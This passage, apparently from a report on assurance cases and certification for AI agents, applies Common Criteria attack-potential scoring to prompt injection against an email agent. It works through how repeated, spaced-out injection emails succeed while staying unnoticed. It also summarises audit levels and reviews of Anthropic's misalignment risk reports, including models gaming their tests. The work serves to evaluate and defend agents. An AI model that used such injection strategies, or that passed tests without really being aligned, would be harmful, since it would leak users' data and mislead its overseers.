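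The vulnerability analysis is a partial exception, because a product must withstand a more capable attacker at EAL5 than at EAL2. Even then, only the functions in the security target have to withstand the attacker, and only in the environment the vendor assumed. The assumed attacker is the same at EAL2 and EAL3, so a product evaluated at EAL3 is examined more closely but doesn't have to be more resistant to attack.

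An assurance level is closer to what the previous section called confidence than to a failure rate, but the standard has no way to convert a level such as EAL4 into a probability such as "95% confident".

### Scoring the attacker's effort

"Basic" and "Moderate" are grades of attack potential, the effort an attacker needs to exploit a weakness. Evaluators calculate attack potential by adding points for five factors.

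| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | 0 for a day or less, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for limits of two to six months, and 19 beyond that |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
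| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack is impossible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Knowledge is restricted if the developer shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical if only a few people have it. The window of opportunity measures how much access an attack needs and whether someone might notice it. The window is unlimited if there is no risk of detection, easy if the attacker needs access for less than a day, moderate for less than a month, and difficult for longer.

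The total determines which of the standard levels the product fails.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Consequence if the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | The product fails at every level. |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | It fails at EAL4 and above. |
| 14–19 | Moderate | It fails at EAL5 and above. |
| 20–24 | High | It fails at EAL6 and EAL7. |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | It can still pass at every level. |

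Common Criteria illustrates the calculation with a PIN of four to six digits. Users may not repeat a digit or choose a run such as 7, 6, 5, 4. In the worst case a user chooses only four digits, which allows 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 PINs. Removing the 14 rising and falling runs leaves 5,026. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but the count resets every five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without triggering the lock. Finding the PIN takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours.

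The attacker in this example has no special skill, knowledge or equipment. The manual gives the attack a score of 1 and treats it as too easy to count as Basic. The score should be at least 2 by the manual's own table, with one point for taking up to a week and another for easy access. Any score from 0 to 9 also counts as Basic. Neither discrepancy affects the result, because a product with this weakness fails at every level.

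A guess succeeds only about once in 5,000 tries, or 0.02% of the time. That is well below the 0.5% limit in the email agent's rate claim, yet the mechanism still fails. Evaluators care about how much effort an attacker needs to succeed eventually, so a low success rate helps little if each attempt is easy.

The points are a guide, and Common Criteria acknowledges that they have not been mathematically proved. Evaluators may choose values between those in the table, and a certification authority may require a different method. Some product types have their own guidance, such as *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Agents would need similar guidance, if only to settle whether a rented cluster of graphics processors is standard or specialised equipment.

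The scoring leaves out the attacker's motivation because evaluators can rarely turn it into a probability of attack. It also rates each weakness separately, so evaluators have to allow for combinations themselves. Several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may be much easier to exploit together.

### Residual vulnerabilities

Suppose the evaluators find an attack on the mail gateway that scores 12 points. At EAL4 the gateway fails, because the assumed attacker could carry out the attack. At EAL2 the same gateway passes with the same weakness, and the evaluators report it as a residual vulnerability, meaning that only an attacker more capable than the assumed one could exploit it.

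For each weakness, the report gives the source, the function it defeats, a description and the value of each factor. A buyer who expects better attackers than the vendor assumed can use this to see what might go wrong. But the list of residual vulnerabilities is unlikely to be complete. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) points out that evaluators don't have to test for weaknesses beyond the assumed attacker's reach. A short list at EAL2 may therefore only reflect a limited search.

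A residual vulnerability is a weakness that the evaluators know exists but have judged too hard to exploit, whereas a residual doubt is an objection that might turn out to be groundless.

The environment an agent runs in can also make a weakness unexploitable. An injection that makes the agent write to a stranger isn't exploitable if the customer's gateway rejects the message. The evaluators can accept this if the security target requires such a gateway, and the customer then has to make sure there is one.

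### An injection that works once in a hundred tries

Suppose the vendor claims in its security target that the agent discloses inbox content only to approved recipients, and relies on the model and a classifier to enforce this. The evaluators find an injection that works in 1% of attempts. Is that a residual vulnerability?

The table scores three ways in which an attacker might exploit it.

| Factor | A layman copies a published wording | A proficient attacker adapts it and spreads his emails over a week | An expert spends a month building a search program and practising on a private copy |
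|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 0 (Basic) | 8 (Basic) | 15 (Moderate) |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who sends one email a minute needs five hours. To avoid notice, he can instead send 43 a day for a week, among the roughly 650 messages the agent receives daily. Either attack is Basic, so the agent would probably fail the vulnerability analysis even at EAL1.

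This verdict is an inference from the general rules. An evaluator might object that Common Criteria allows a different rating when an attack relies on "unlikely chance occurrences", and that one success in a hundred is unlikely. But the manual also lets evaluators extrapolate from an initial test to show that repeated attempts will probably succeed. An attacker can easily send many emails, so eventual success isn't unlikely.

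A better classifier may not change the rating. Suppose it cuts the success rate to one in 20,000, and an attacker can make 1,000 attempts a day without anyone noticing. The attacker has a 95% chance of success within 60 days, which scores 7 points for time. If nothing else about the attack is difficult, it is still Basic. If the company would probably notice an attack that lasted that long, the window of opportunity becomes difficult and adds 10 points, for a total of 17. Detecting repeated attempts can therefore add more points than a 200-fold reduction in the success rate.

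The expert's attack in the last column would be residual up to EAL4, but perhaps not for long. Evaluators must rate the lowest-scoring route they know of, so once the expert publishes his wording or his program and a layman can use it, the score falls towards zero.

The vendor would do better to change what the security target claims. If the mail gateway is part of the product and the claim is that no email reaches an unapproved address, an injection can succeed against the model without defeating the security function. The evaluators would then attack the gateway, a conventional program that they know how to examine. The classifier could remain as an extra safeguard outside the claim. The certificate would not cover injections that misuse approved recipients or leak data through the browser, so the assurance case would have to address those separately.

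### PINs, fingerprints and error rates

Version 2 of Common Criteria, which was still current in 2005, had a separate rating, called strength of function, for mechanisms such as PINs. Its grades of basic, medium and high corresponded to attackers with low, moderate and high attack potential. A developer claimed a minimum strength, and the evaluators checked the analysis behind it. Version 3 dropped the rating and moved the work into the general vulnerability analysis, where it remains.

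Strength of function rated the effort needed to defeat a mechanism, not how often the mechanism failed. This makes it a less natural grade for an injection classifier than it might seem, although an attacker can beat either kind of mechanism by luck. Under the old rules, a classifier's 1% miss rate would not have improved its rating if each attempt took little effort.

The PIN analysis also depends on a calculation that can't be done for a classifier. The design determines the number of possible PINs, so if users choose them at random, a layman and an expert have the same one in 5,026 chance of guessing correctly on the first try. (Since people tend to choose badly, evaluators must assume the worst case.) No such figure follows from the design of a language model, and skilled attackers do much better against one than unskilled attackers do.

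Biometric systems are a closer comparison because evaluators have to measure their error rates. Idiap, a Swiss research institute, distinguishes three:

- The **false accept rate** is the share of "zero-effort" impostors whom the system accepts. Such an impostor claims to be someone else but presents his own finger or face.
- The **false reject rate** is the share of genuine users whom it turns away.
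- The **impostor attack presentation accept rate** is the share of deliberate forgeries it accepts, such as a fake finger.

A fingerprint reader might accept one in 10,000 zero-effort impostors and one in five good silicone fingers (illustrative figures). Both rates are correct, but only the second matters to an owner who expects forgers.

The standards keep these measurements separate. In the first part of standard 19989, ISO/IEC (2020) adds biometric functions and evaluation activities to Common Criteria. The second part covers recognition performance and leaves most forgeries out of scope, while the third covers forgery detection. Evaluators therefore have a recognised way to include error rates in a security evaluation, which is an encouraging precedent for certifying claims about an agent's failure rate.

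Several of these practices would carry over well to agents. Evaluators could count blocked harmless mail separately from missed attacks, and report the miss rate for each family of injections, much as biometric testers treat photographs and masks as different kinds of attack.

The false accept rate itself does not carry over to AI agents, because it relies on a stable source of errors. A zero-effort impostor can't change his fingerprint after a rejection, so if the testers recruit people who resemble the eventual users, the measured rate should be a fair guide to the errors in use. But an attacker who writes emails can change every word after each failure, so the rate depends on the particular attacker as much as on the agent.

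A successful attack on an agent can also spread further than one on a fingerprint reader. An injection that works on one copy will often work on every copy with the same model and controls, whereas an impostor whose fingerprint happens to match one user's gains access to only one account.

Forged biometrics are more like injections, because forgers also adapt. A new material or printing method can make last year's acceptance rate obsolete. Measuring error rates hasn't solved this problem for biometric evaluators, and it wouldn't solve it for the evaluators of an agent.

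### Protection profiles and exact conformance

Products are hard to compare when each vendor chooses what to claim. A protection profile sets the claims for a whole type of product, without reference to any particular design. A group of buyers could write one for email agents, listing the functions every such agent must have and the attackers it must resist.

A vendor's security target then states how closely it follows the profile. Under strict conformance, the vendor must meet the whole profile and may add further claims. CC:2022 formally introduces exact conformance, under which the evaluation may not go beyond the profile. CCMB explains that a security target claiming exact conformance also can't claim a separate assurance package, which rules out claiming an EAL. A buyer won't find "EAL4" on the certificate, but its absence doesn't mean the evaluation was poor.

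A profile can specify activities for each function instead of a general level. In the biometric field, a technical community called BIO-iTC writes supporting documents that contain these activities. Under *SD BIO v1.1*, a product should pass if the evaluators complete every activity successfully, and an evaluator who wants to fail it must explain why the activities were not enough. Some of these documents are compulsory. For example, *SD BIO enrl v1.0* covers the enrolment of users, and where it is relevant, other countries recognise a certificate only if the evaluators applied it.

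The change makes evaluations more consistent, because two laboratories doing the same activities should reach the same verdict. It also moves much of the judgement from the evaluators to the people who write the profile. That is probably a good trade-off for a product whose weaknesses are well understood, but a fixed list of injection tests for an agent would have the same defect as any other static test.

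A profile for agents could avoid some of this by specifying an adaptive attack rather than a list of prompts. It could fix the attacker's time, skill, number of attempts and access to the defences, and let the evaluators word the attacks. The results would be less repeatable, because one laboratory's testers may be better than another's. Whoever writes the profile would have to decide how much repeatability to give up.

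Vendors are still moving to the new edition. According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a summary by the testing laboratory atsec, new evaluations with exact conformance can start under the previous version, 3.1, until 31 December 2026. New evaluations under CC:2022 can use profiles written for version 3.1 until 31 December 2027. To know what a recent certificate covers, a reader therefore needs to know which edition the evaluators used.

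### What happens after certification

CCMB distinguishes assurance at the end of an evaluation from the maintenance of that assurance while the product is in use. The evaluators examined one version of the product in the configurations that the security target describes. The certificate remains an accurate record of that work, but each change to the product or to what attackers know makes it weaker evidence about the running product.

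Evidence can go out of date before the certificate is issued. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security wants evaluators to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass between the search and the final reporting. For an agent, even 30 days may be too long, because new injections and model updates can arrive at any time.

Vendors of conventional products often add a component on flaw remediation, which covers how they receive reports of flaws, correct them and inform users. An agent's vendor should do the same, but an agent's flaws may be harder to correct. A programmer can usually fix a faulty address check without altering the rest of the gateway, but retraining a model against one injection may change how it responds to others, so the evaluators would have to repeat many of their tests.

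A product isn't certified just because its components are. When a function depends on two components together, Common Criteria requires evaluators to test it on the finished combination. If a vendor gave a supplier's certified language model a browser, a mailbox and new instructions, the laboratory would have to test resistance to injection again on the complete agent.

A certificate can still be good evidence for part of an assurance case. If the company buys a certified mail gateway, the certificate may support the subclaim that the gateway rejects every unapproved recipient. The case's author should check that the security target includes this function, that the company runs the evaluated version in an evaluated configuration, and that the company meets the assumptions about the gateway's surroundings. The author should also read the residual vulnerabilities, if the vendor will share them,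 and search for weaknesses published since the evaluation. A certificate for the gateway can't establish the other subclaim, that every message goes through the gateway, because that depends on the company's own network.

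## Assurance levels for AI agents and their developers

A certificate for a mail gateway covers the product as the vendor ships it. The company's email agent also depends on a rented model, the permissions the company has set and the staff who approve its actions. Researchers have proposed assurance levels for agents as their owners run them, and for the companies that build the models.

- The Agent Reliability Profile of Hsu and colleagues has three levels for the evidence about one deployment.
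- Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models.
- *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, from July 2026, contains a scale for robots that runs from T0 to T5.

| | Profile levels | AI Assurance Levels | Robot levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the level grades | The evidence about one deployment | An audit of a developer | How far the evidence and safeguards justify trusting a robot with a given task in a given setting |
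| Who examines | The owner at Levels 1 and 2, an independent assessor at Level 3 | Outside auditors at every level | Left to each field's standards |
| Access | Documents and settings at Level 1, the running agent at Levels 2 and 3 | From an API and a few internal documents up to the whole company | Left to each field's standards |
| Claim at the lowest level | "This is what we believe we have deployed" | A short examination found no glaring problems. | None |
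| Claim at the highest level | An outsider ran the tests and found no critical control failure. | The company is complying, even allowing for attempts to cheat. | Trust stays justified while the robot and its surroundings change. |

### Asserted, validated and verified

At Level 1, the Profile is "asserted". Software reads the owner's documents and settings and compiles them into a Profile, which a named person checks and signs. Nobody runs the agent, but compiling the Profile can still reveal mistakes. If the bank's policy gives an agent read-only access but its credentials also allow writing, the Profile records the conflict. Hsu and colleagues want Level 1 to be cheap enough for a bank to list all its agents this way.

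At Level 2, "validated", the bank tests the agent in its own environment. In the read-only example, the testers would try to make the agent write something. If the agent passes, the bank can claim that it found no critical control failure under the conditions it tested.

Hsu and colleagues' Level 3, "verified", differs from Level 2 only in that a qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs a separate report. This removes much of the doubt about whether the bank ran its tests properly and reported them honestly, but not about whether the tests were hard enough. If the test plan contains only a fixed set of known injections, an assessor who repeats it will get the same misleading result.

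Even at Level 3, a buyer can't compare two agents, because the assessors tested each one in a different environment. The draft therefore adds a separate comparability flag for agents that go through a shared test environment, where an independent assessor uses hidden scenarios that change over time. The flag isn't a fourth level because it provides no further assurance about how the agent behaves in the bank's own systems. An agent could do very well in the shared environment while the bank had only Level 1 evidence about its real permissions.

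### The lowest axis sets the headline

A bank can have strong evidence about one part of its claim and weak evidence about another, so each of the Profile's four axes gets its own level. The headline is the lowest of them:

headline level = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

Suppose a bank runs the email agent and has this evidence:

| Axis | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The bank measured how long reviewers took over approvals and how many planted mistakes they caught. | 2 |
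| Domain | A policy limits the agent to mail from retail customers in the UK. Nobody has tested what it does with other mail. | 1 |
| Actions | An independent assessor tried every forbidden action with the agent's credentials. | 3 |
| Controls | The same assessor tested the gateway, the classifier and the limit on messages per session. | 3 |

The headline is min(2, 1, 3, 3), which is Level 1. The average, 2.25, would hide the fact that nobody has tested the agent on mail from outside its domain. If the bank runs that test itself and finds no critical failure, the headline rises to Level 2. Level 3 would require an independent assessor to test both the domain and the autonomy claims. For the autonomy claim, the assessor would also need the bank's approval logs, because only those logs show whether its reviewers think before they approve. More work on the gateway would not change the headline.

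Under this rule, a bank that has tested nothing also gets a headline of Level 1, so the headline alone does not reflect the assessor's work on actions and controls. The Profile also shows all four levels, and a buyer should read them.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that a bank with thousands of agents could have an independent assessor verify the shared platform once, at Level 3. Most agents on that platform could then stay at Level 1, and the bank would pay for further testing only where the risk justified it. The platform's Profile covers containment, but it is not evidence that any particular agent does its job well.

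### Auditing the developer

The AI Assurance Levels indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

| Level | Typical duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents about that system | In three weeks of testing, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. | Most of what the company tells them |
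| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the models' internals, safety cases, records of decisions and interviews with staff | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. | That the parts they sampled are typical, and that nobody is actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
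| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them. | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, who could be defined as companies that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027.

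Their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

The audits cover companies because a sound finding about one system can mislead people about everything else the company does. A developer might have a well-controlled public product but also an internal model with broader permissions and fewer safeguards. It might protect its API well but leave the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards. At AAL-1, auditors concentrate on a single system, so they can conclude little about the rest of the company.

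For the email agent's owner, an audit of the model's developer is evidence about a supplier. An AAL-2 audit might support a subclaim that the developer ran the injection tests it published, but it can't show that the owner's browser is filtered or that the owner's staff read what they approve. Hsu and colleagues accept vendor assessments as evidence within a Profile, but never as a substitute for a claim about the deployment.

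### One level for risk and evidence together

Unlike both schemes, the robot scale grades the risk as well as the evidence. A robot's level depends on how well it does the task, how much risk remains, how dependable its hardware and safeguards are, how good the evidence is, and how well people govern its use. Its level can't be higher than the weakest safety-critical item supports. A highly general robot may therefore stay at T1 or T2 because its monitoring is poor, while a simple industrial machine may reach T4 within a small, thoroughly tested area. The owner may have to lower the level if evidence expires or an incident remains unresolved.

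Combining everything this way stops impressive abilities from making up for weak safeguards. But a T1 robot might be one that careful tests have shown to be risky, or one that nobody has tested much. The level doesn't distinguish the two, though a buyer should respond to them differently.

The proposal is explicitly not a certification scheme, and each field would have to set its own thresholds. The level names could also be confused, because T4 on the robot scale means a high degree of justified trust, while T4 in the Profile's autonomy tiers means only that the agent acts without approval.

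### Two entries on the label

An agent's label should therefore have one entry for how rigorously someone examined it and another for the residual risk they measured.

Suppose an independent assessor makes 2,000 adaptive injection attempts against the email agent, and 20 of them make it open a web address that contains text from the inbox. The agent can accurately be described as both "independently verified", because an outsider ran the tests, and "hijacked in 1% of attempts". If the attempts were statistically independent, the result supports an upper limit of about 1.5% on the hijack rate at 95% confidence. With 300 attempts a month, the owner should expect about three leaks a month.

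The Profile's rules would probably allow this combination at Level 3, because opening a web page is a permitted action for this agent and the draft leaves cybersecurity adequacy out of scope. If a hijack made the agent attempt a forbidden action even once, the agent might fail one of the Profile's floors, which would block it at every level. Brundage and colleagues also distinguish confidence in an assessment from the quality of a developer's safeguards, noting that an auditor could, in principle, be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

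Three agents with invented results show what a single grade would lose:

| Agent | Examination | Measured residual risk | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Level 3 | 20 of 2,000 adaptive attempts succeeded. | Improve the defences, or limit what a leak can expose. |
| B | Level 2 | None of 300 attempts with known attacks succeeded. | Commission a harder test. |
| C | Level 1 | Not measured | Measure it before relying on the agent. |

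Someone who combined the two columns might well rate all three as "medium".

Agent B has the lower limit, 1%, but its owner ran the test and used only known attacks. Suppose a buyer sees a 10% chance that A's limit of 1.5% is wrong and a 40% chance that B's is. The chance that the next attack succeeds is then at most about 11% for A and 41% for B, by the worst-case formula of Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright. The 10% and 40% are illustrative, but a buyer has to make a judgement like this and needs both entries to make it.

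A label for agent A might read:

> The examination reached Level 3 on all four axes. An independent assessor tested configuration 14 in November 2026, with attachments out of scope. The same assessor measured the residual risk and found that 20 of 2,000 adaptive attempts by an attacker who could only send email leaked inbox content. One session can expose at most 20 messages.

The risk entry states who measured the attack success rate, because an agent can be at Level 3 on every axis even when that rate comes from the vendor. If nobody has measured the rate, the entry should read "not measured", because buyers may assume a blank means the rate is low.

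### Objections to levels and labels

Many buyers will treat Level 3 as a safety score of three out of three. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Two entries help, because "20 of 2,000 attempts leaked inbox content" is hard to mistake for an endorsement. Plainer names would help too. Hsu and colleagues describe Level 3 in their summary as "self-reported, independently tested", which is less likely to mislead than "verified". A vendor could still quote the level and leave out the rate, but the label's owner could forbid that as a condition of use.

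Vendors can also choose an easy scope, because the minimum rule prevents them from skipping a weak axis but not from defining a trivial domain. An agent could reach Level 3 on all four axes for summarising internal newsletters, and the vendor could advertise it as a Level 3 email agent. The Profile lists what is out of scope, so a careful buyer can compare that list with the intended use. Hsu and colleagues would also treat any claim without evidence as unprofiled.

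For audits of developers, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set the criteria and to widen the scope when they find a problem. They propose standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and at AAL-3 they require someone other than the company to pay the auditor. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they say the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion. These are good replies, but most of them need a regulator, an insurer or a large customer to insist on them, because a developer that hires its own auditor otherwise has little reason to adopt them.

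The most practical difficulty is that models change faster than anyone can audit them. If a developer updates its model every six weeks, a four-month audit will finish two updates behind. Brundage and colleagues accept that findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They would check faster-changing things more often, with a deep review of governance once or twice a year, an extra review after each major release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the model's behaviour. Findings would lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer held.

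Other schemes update assurance on a fixed schedule. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the insurance start-up AIUC that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. But if the model changes the day after a test, the agent could operate for almost three months with an outdated result. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which a Profile lapses every few days or weeks unless its owner renews it with fresh information.

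Separate entries make model updates easier to manage because each entry can expire on its own. An update immediately makes the attack success rate out of date, but the assessor's finding that all mail goes through the gateway holds until someone changes the network. The owner could then mark the risk entry "not measured since the update" and repeat only the attacks, which costs much less than a new examination. Under the draft's current rules, a model update can void the whole Profile. That looks safer, but it gives owners a reason to argue that each update is too small to count.

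### The audits promised for December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. In September, they signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described several layers of oversight, from internal risk reviews to outside auditors, whose reports the boards would review independently.

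The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

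Some of the planned controls are directly relevant to agents. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying these controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

Much less is known about the standards for the audits. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. A three-week test through an API and several years of unrestricted access would both seem to satisfy the commitment to hire an auditor, although the first is AAL-1 and the second is close to AAL-3.

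The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. If a company asks its new auditor to help write those standards, the auditor will later be checking its own work, which is one of the conflicts Desai warns about.

Once the reports appear, an author who wants to cite one in the email agent's case should find out which systems the auditors examined, what access they had, who chose the scope and whether they were free to publish unfavourable findings. The author should also check that the company still rents the model version the auditors examined.

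## Reviewing a case: where arguments have broken

A person who has to judge an assurance case often had no part in writing it. She may be the owner who approves the agent, an auditor, or a customer deciding whether to rely on it. She may also have two days to examine an argument that a team spent three months building, so it helps to work in a fixed order:

1. Read the top claim and write down what would make it false.
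2. Find the inference that carries the most weight.
3. Ask how the same evidence could have appeared if the claim were false.
4. Check that the scope and dates of the evidence match those of the claim.
5. Read the record of defeaters and compare it with the objections noted so far.

The reviewer reads the team's defeaters last so that she can list her own objections first. She should also ignore any overall confidence figure until she has finished, since Graydon and Holloway showed that an argument can receive a high calculated figure even when part of it is worthless.

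### What the claim commits anyone to

RobotCorp, the fictional company in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, makes robots that work alongside people. Its trial case claims that the probability of unacceptable harm from its coding agent over three months is below one in 10,000. A reviewer can't judge that figure without knowing what counts as unacceptable harm. An injured worker surely counts, but a robot that swings at someone and misses might not, and stolen source code might not either.

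The three-month period is also ambiguous, because it could refer to when the agent acts or to when the harm occurs. The agent might write a dangerous line of code in March that causes a robot to injure someone in December. The team raises a related challenge to its own claim about taking the agent offline, which is that some of the agent's code may already be in products that customers have bought.

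The paper suggests asking whether the case defines each term, and whether professions use it differently. A safety engineer may take "harm" to mean injury, while a security engineer includes theft. The reviewer can check by replacing the word with its full definition wherever it appears and seeing whether each step still follows. If she can't find a definition, she should send the case back before reading further.

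RobotCorp's figure of one in 10,000 also makes its case look more mature than it is. The company has not yet built the controls, and all but one of the recorded defeaters are unresolved. Any percentage attached to the claim at this stage would mostly reflect guesses about future work, so a reviewer should prefer the entry "Not yet assessed" to a number.

The case was still good enough for a decision about funding further work. But someone could later present the same document at a meeting about deployment, so the reviewer should check which decision the authors wrote it for.

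### The step between the tests and the claim

A reviewer can find the inference that matters most by supposing that each step fails in turn and checking how much of the argument still holds. For an AI agent, that inference is usually the step from test results to behaviour in use. Reviewers can easily overlook it because the test report may run to a hundred pages while the reason for applying its results to the deployment takes a single line.

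*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines this step for agents that help commanders direct operations. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard and colleagues worry that testers could fully keep such a promise and still have little basis for predicting how the agents will behave in the field.

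They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that established methods rely on. In their view, agents weaken all eight. For example, testers assume that they can bound a system's behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the rest, but an agent chooses its own sources and tools as it works. Testers also assume that the system running today is the one they tested last week, but an agent with a memory may have changed since then without anyone modifying it.

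Suppose the email agent keeps notes on the people who write to it. The testers made 600 injection attempts, each starting with an empty memory, and none succeeded. After a month in use, the memory holds notes from 20,000 messages, some of them sent by attackers. An assessor who compares the running configuration with the recorded one will find no difference. The test result is still correct for an agent with an empty memory, but the agent was never tested with the notes it now holds.

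Richard and colleagues point out that test evidence depends on the article tested, the test conditions, the points sampled and the measures used. The reviewer can ask the author to justify each one. In this example, the author might have good answers about the test mailboxes, the choice of attacks and the program that counted leaks, but none about the memory.

A figure for single outputs is also a poor guide to the result of a long task, because each output becomes the input to the next step. An agent with a 99% chance of doing what testers expected at each of 20 independent steps would complete the whole task as expected only 82% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, since an early mistake can change everything that follows.

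Missing arguments are sometimes visible in the diagram. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found a published framework that places evidence directly beneath the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The CAE notation allows the argument to be left out when the reasoning is obvious, but the step from a finite set of tests to no risk is not obvious.

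A reviewer who finds an unexamined inference doesn't have to reject the whole case. Richard and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't support broad claims about a whole agentic system, but may support narrower ones as they mature. A narrower claim might cover a limited set of missions, a constraint that software enforces while the agent runs, or the measured variation between runs. For the email agent, the company could restrict the claim to sessions that start with an empty memory, and have software clear the memory each time. Where evidence can only come from use, Richard and colleagues want an expiry condition on that evidence and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty.

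Their paper identifies human supervision as one of the things that agents make harder, but does not assess methods for testing it, because that requires experiments with people. An author whose argument relies on a commander or an office worker to catch the agent's mistakes can't cite the paper as support for that reliance.

### A conclusion that was right for other reasons

The third step is to imagine that the claim is false and look for ways the evidence could still have appeared. Barrett and colleagues did this in their review of Google DeepMind's safety case, pointing out that a model might have failed the tests simply because it handled tools badly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the opposite possibility for tests of a model's values. Companies report good results, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on the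 tests.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

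On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence, because a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

The pattern recurred with Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. This one is about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other forms of misalignment.

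In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same methods would have produced it even when the risk was higher.

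The grounds for a conclusion matter even when everyone accepts it, because they determine how long it will remain valid. A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities may fail when the next model is more capable, even if every safeguard still works. A reader who thought the conclusion depended on the safeguards would see no reason to review it again.

The email agent could have the same problem. Suppose the case's author attributes a low leak rate to the classifier, but a reviewer suspects that the real reason is the short list of approved addresses at the mail gateway. If the company later adds 2,000 customers to the list, leaks may rise even though the classifier hasn't changed. The case should list changes to the address list among the events that void the claim, but the author had no reason to include them because he or she credited the classifier.

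The reviewer should therefore say both whether she believes the claim and whether this case establishes it. If her answers differ, the author needs to rewrite the argument around the grounds that actually support the claim. If she approved the old version because its conclusion is right, the owner would watch for the wrong changes.

### Scope, dates and what the public version omits

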